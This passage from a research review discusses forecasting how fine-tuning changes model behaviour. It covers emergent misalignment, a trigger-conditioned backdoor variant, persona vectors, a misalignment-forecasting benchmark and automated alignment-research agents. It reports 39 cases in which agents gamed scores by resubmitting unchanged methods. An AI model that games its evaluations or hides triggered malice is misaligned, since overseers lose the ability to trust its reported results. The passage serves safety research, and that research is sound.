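Trott grants that if fully automated agents could study every new model quickly, researchers might have less need to guess about models nobody has examined. But he thinks they would still need a framework for saying how models resemble one another, even with masses of data about each one. This is a good reason for scientists to want a theory of transfer, but it is less likely to persuade a lab that only wants to know whether its finished model is safe. A stronger reason for the lab is that it has to choose data and settings before the next model exists, and only findings that carry over from earlier models can inform those choices.

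The teams that built the labelling and circuit-explaining agents scored each explanation on the model it described. Bai and colleagues' reviewing agent comes closer to a test of transfer, but when it tries a finding on another model, it runs the experiment instead of forecasting the result. An agent's ability to forecast could be tested directly:

1. An agent studies model A with all its tools and writes an explanation.
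2. Without access to model B, but knowing how its training differed from A's, the agent makes forecasts about B. These could cover whether B has a component that does the same job, when it appears in training, what disabling it will do, and how B will answer inputs on which similar models disagree. The agent gives each forecast a probability.
3. A separate program tests B and scores the forecasts.

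A simple score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the agent has studied a version of Pythia-14M whose main word-sense head is in layer 3, and is 90% sure that the same will be true of another seed. It will be right about half the time, and its average score will be

0.5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.41.

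Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would score 0.25. An agent that was 90% sure that attention to the helpful word will rise most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would score 0.01 on the seeds Rivière and Trott examined. The experiment would therefore penalize an agent for treating a chance feature of one model as a general fact.

The test needs a control for recall, since an agent may have read about the Pythia models. The same agent should also make forecasts without having studied A, and only the improvement over those forecasts would be evidence for its explanation. Recall would help less with freshly trained models, like those of Li and colleagues. Their experiment is the closest precedent for this test, but they inspected each new model before predicting its behaviour.

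Researchers could make the test harder by changing first the seed, then the size, then the data or the later training. They would need many models at each stage, because nine correct forecasts out of nine would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. Agents have an advantage over human researchers here because they can easily repeat a study. An agent could study dozens of seeds, report which parts of its explanation recur, and base its probabilities on how often they do. Training dozens of versions of a model as large as the coding assistant would cost too much, so the forecasts would have to come from smaller models or from the few predecessors the lab has kept.

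## Whether anyone can forecast what a training run will produce

The lab can use its older models to forecast how the next one will behave only if the new training resembles the old in the ways that matter, and it is hard to know in advance which ways those are. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code only in the presence of a trigger, it misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger appeared.

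Researchers had some warning, because Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few harmful training examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless data weakened it somewhat. But a model that has stopped refusing bad requests is different from one that volunteers malice, and researchers did not expect the malice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, attribute the surprise to the gap between how people would describe the training task, "producing insecure code", and its effect, "being generally evil". Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, count the result among several findings about generalization that surprised researchers. Their mentor, Niels Warncke, was one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment.

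### An explanation that came after the result

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that training on wrong answers in fields other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, while the matching sets of right answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

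To find the cause of the misalignment, the researchers ran the original and retrained models on the same 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features had become more active. They picked 1,000 candidates, strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model had learned from its pretraining text how a certain kind of character behaves, and training on bad answers made it act more like that character in general.

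The explanation is well supported because the interventions worked in both directions. But the method starts from a model that already misbehaves. The team came closest to a forecast by using the feature's activity as an early warning, which sometimes identified a training procedure as harmful before sampled answers showed any misalignment.

Knowing about persona features also isn't enough to predict which training runs will produce a misaligned model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. Screening only for malicious content would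 not have caught the aesthetic preferences dataset.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining text about AI differed. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had behaved much better beforehand. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute why narrow data have such broad effects.

### Measuring the data before training

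Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, come closer to a forecast. Researchers choose a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then prompt the model to show it in some runs and suppress it in others. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction called the trait's persona vector. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted the personality changes from narrow fine-tuning and could also control them.

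To forecast how training will change a trait, researchers use the trait's persona vector, v, scaled to length 1. Before training, they record the current model's activations on the training examples and on its own answers to the same questions. They subtract the second set from the first and average the results to get d. The forecast is the projection of d onto v, written v · d. For example, suppose there are only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). A dataset with d = (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the trait should increase. A dataset with d = (2, −1.5) differs even more from the model's own answers, but its projection is 0, so the trait should stay about the same.

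This is a prediction from the training setup, since a lab can rank datasets by projection without training on any of them. To convert a projection into a rate of bad behaviour, however, the lab would have to fine-tune some models and compare. Other evidence suggests that a model's internals contain information about its future behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

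The main limit is that somebody has to name the trait. A lab about to train on insecure code in early 2025 might well have checked for careless programming, but would have had little reason to check for malice. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure yields no usable direction for some traits, though a related fine-tuned model can sometimes supply one.

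The method also needs an existing model, so it can't predict what pretraining on a new collection of text will produce. The model may not have to be fully trained, though, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early checkpoints of an OLMo 3 model still steered the final version.

Predicting a trait is also easier than preventing it. In preventative steering, researchers add the trait's persona vector to the activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this on data that raised the expression of various traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The steering only partly suppressed the traits.

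Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to do without a trait vector. They averaged a model's activations over a whole training set, then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The altered answers served as the forecast. The training sets looked innocuous but were designed to instil a preference, for example for pandas. These are the results for Qwen3-14B when asked for its favourites:

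| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right in three cases out of four, but it missed by 40.5 percentage points on average. A prediction of no change would have missed by 46. The researchers reported whichever multiple gave the best result instead of fixing it beforehand, so even these figures overstate the method's accuracy.

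### Five thousand forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with over 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception. Each question gives a model, a dataset and a type of failure. The forecaster states the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will raise the failure rate significantly, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions. For the final test, they held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, to imitate a lab forecasting a stronger model's behavior from results on weaker ones.

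They scored forecasters on how well each ranked positive cases above negative ones, as Li and colleagues did for the parenthesis models. Frontier models that only read the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448, and the researchers' system scored 0.801.

In this system, an agent built on GPT-5 searches the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. A second step rates how coherently the data push a model towards each failure, and takes the highest rating as the dataset's general push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical fit combines these ratings with how often each failure occurred in other runs and the target model's existing tendency towards it, but relies almost entirely on the general push.

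Chen and colleagues included that measure because earlier work, including OpenAI's, had traced emergent misalignment to a broad persona. Researchers found this explanation too late to predict the first case, but it helped them predict later ones. This is some of the best evidence that case studies can reveal regularities.

The forecasts are still of modest value. The answer was yes for about 22% of the test questions, so forecasting 22% every time would give an average squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The system's error was 0.134, roughly a fifth lower. Given the same four measures, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the system, but its probabilities were so far off that its error was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

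The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour in conversation. When the researchers used the system to remove risky examples from real training data, Petri audits of the resulting model showed no clear benefit. Every question also names the failure, as a persona vector requires. The forecasting agent reads the data without examining the target's internals, so the result provides little evidence about what interpretability could add.

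Hunter and colleagues asked a related question about 24 traits, among them cooperation and power-seeking. They trained three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured how the other traits changed. They then compared ways of predicting these side effects, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if it is unrelated to them:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
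|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model in its prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement | 0.21–0.35 |

Claude did not do much better, scoring about 0.32, when told to assume that the traits go together as they do in people. This approach failed in some cases. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

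Extrapolating from other models worked best here, but someone has to fine-tune those models first, and two of the three were the base and chat versions of the same model. On the alignment-forecasting benchmark, a majority vote among weaker models trained on the same data did worse than the system that read the data. So extrapolation isn't always best, though both studies found it risky to rely on a language model's unaided judgement.

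The 0.42 is a reason for caution when forecasting what a new training recipe will produce. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples, can have noticeably different side effects from fine-tuning, even when the model and the intended trait are the same.

### Reading a run while it happens

A lab could also try to forecast how a run will end from its early stages. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies two runs in which a large Qwen3 model learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. One run improved steadily and the other stalled.

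They generated hypotheses about how behaviour changed over the successful run. A language model produced one set by summarizing the transcripts in stages. For another, they ran the transcripts through a sparse autoencoder trained on a different model, Gemma, and looked for features that became more or less active as training went on. A language model then grouped related features into "meta-features", such as one for speaking like Napoleon.

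To test a hypothesis, language-model judges read two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and chose which came later, once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis counted as significant if it improved their accuracy by more than chance would explain. Only 3 of the summarizer's 14 hypotheses were significant (21%), compared with 9 of 20 single features (45%) and 26 of 29 meta-features (90%). The figures for the summarizer and the single features are hard to check because none of the examples the paper lists for them is significant.

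Human experts had rated the summarizer's hypotheses the most helpful, but their ratings poorly predicted which hypotheses would work. When 32 volunteers tried the task, the hypothesis that the model increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28.

Distinguishing early from late steps in a finished run does not forecast its outcome. Yan and colleagues came closer to a forecast by comparing the two runs, which earned similar rewards until step 9. The features distinguished the runs from step 6 onward, mainly because of one feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The stalled run never learned to use that tool. This is a useful diagnosis, but with only one good run and one bad one, almost any early difference would look like a predictor. The researchers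 would need to check the same feature in new runs to find out whether it predicts stalling.

### Agents that change training

If agents could reliably produce the model a lab wants, the lab might care less about forecasting. Chen Yueh-Han, who led the forecasting benchmark, also led a project at Anthropic that tested whether agents can do this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

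Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the fraction of the gap to 100% that the model closed, so improving from 60% to 70% scored 0.25. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

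The agents reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. For each failure, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Petri audit results improved for almost every failure. In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

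The agents relied mostly on search, trying about 150 methods per failure and keeping the best. The methods were usually variations on the dominant approach in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. In most of the 39 cases of cheating, agents exploited this randomness by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. The transfer results show that the improvements weren't just luck, but they don't show that an agent could predict which method would work.

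This is the kind of unexplained recipe that Biderman and colleagues warned about. The lack of understanding matters more for failures without a benchmark, where the agents have no score to improve, than for results the lab can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this, and propose training a forecaster to predict a new model's rare failures from its training setup and the failures of earlier versions. They did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a coding assistant would probably undergo.

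Agents do worse when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days for each, and thousands of dollars of computing. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the results. The agents handled all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

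One of the questions was how language models' personas are structured and how well they can be controlled. The agent planned to show that trained traits transfer to behaviours outside the training, but dropped the idea when an early test found no evidence of this. It had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its reviewer objected that the traits were hand-picked and that the measure might be circular. The agent's one interesting finding was that training a model only on a misaligned style did not make it broadly misaligned.

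Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of the other project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models. But a theory of generalization would require the skills these agents lacked, such as designing a strong enough test and knowing when a negative result is meaningful. By contrast, Anthropic's agents started with a defined failure and a score that measured their progress in fixing it.

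Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome before the experiment. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. Of the eleven collaborators who answered another question, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Nobody has yet held a comparable contest, with forecasts recorded in advance, to predict what new training recipes will do.

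### A test with registered forecasts

Such a contest could compare four kinds of forecaster: agents that can examine the starting model's internals, the same agents with only the data and the model's outputs, human experts, and simple extrapolation from earlier runs. The procedure could be as follows:

1. An independent group designs training recipes that differ from published ones in their data, their training method or both. Some should use ordinary data that nobody has designed to cause trouble.
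2. Before any training, each forecaster registers probabilities for a fixed list of behaviours, and also names up to ten other changes it expects.
3. The group trains several models on each recipe with different seeds, and auditors who haven't seen the forecasts measure the results.
4. Judges score the probabilities by squared error, and count how many of the largest unlisted changes each forecaster named.

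Both groups of agents should use the same language model and budget, so that any difference between them comes from access to internals. The human experts need the same training data and enough time to read it. Extrapolation should include trial runs on smaller models, because a forecast that takes more resources than a trial run and predicts no better has little practical use. If anyone develops a theory that makes such predictions, the comparison can include it too.

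The open-ended list matters because persona vectors and the existing benchmark both start with a failure that someone has already named. Before 2025, a forecaster asked about training on insecure code might have given a sensible probability for every outcome on a supplied list and still not mentioned malice towards users. The test would show whether examining the model helps an agent think of outcomes like this.

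The number of recipes matters more than the number of questions about each, because failures from the same dataset tend to occur together. Suppose access to internals lowers the squared error by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between recipes. With ten recipes, the standard error is 0.019, about as large as the advantage. With 40, it falls to 0.009, and the advantage would be reasonably clear.

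If agents with access to model internals kept their lead on unfamiliar kinds of recipe, they could partly substitute for a theory, even if nobody could state the law behind their forecasts. If they led only on familiar recipes, they would have the same weakness as the fit to the parenthesis models. If extrapolation matched them on every kind of recipe, labs could forecast behaviour as they forecast loss, without much help from interpretability. If every forecaster did badly on new recipes, the case for a theory would be as strong as before, though the result would not show that a theory was achievable.

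Anthropic could start testing forecasts of training results with little extra work by having its automated researchers record the scores they expect. Each agent already has to write up its method, including the data and training settings, and the system freezes this document before the agent sees any result. If the agents had also recorded their expected scores, the 1,601 methods would have given Anthropic a lot of evidence on whether they could predict what their training would do.
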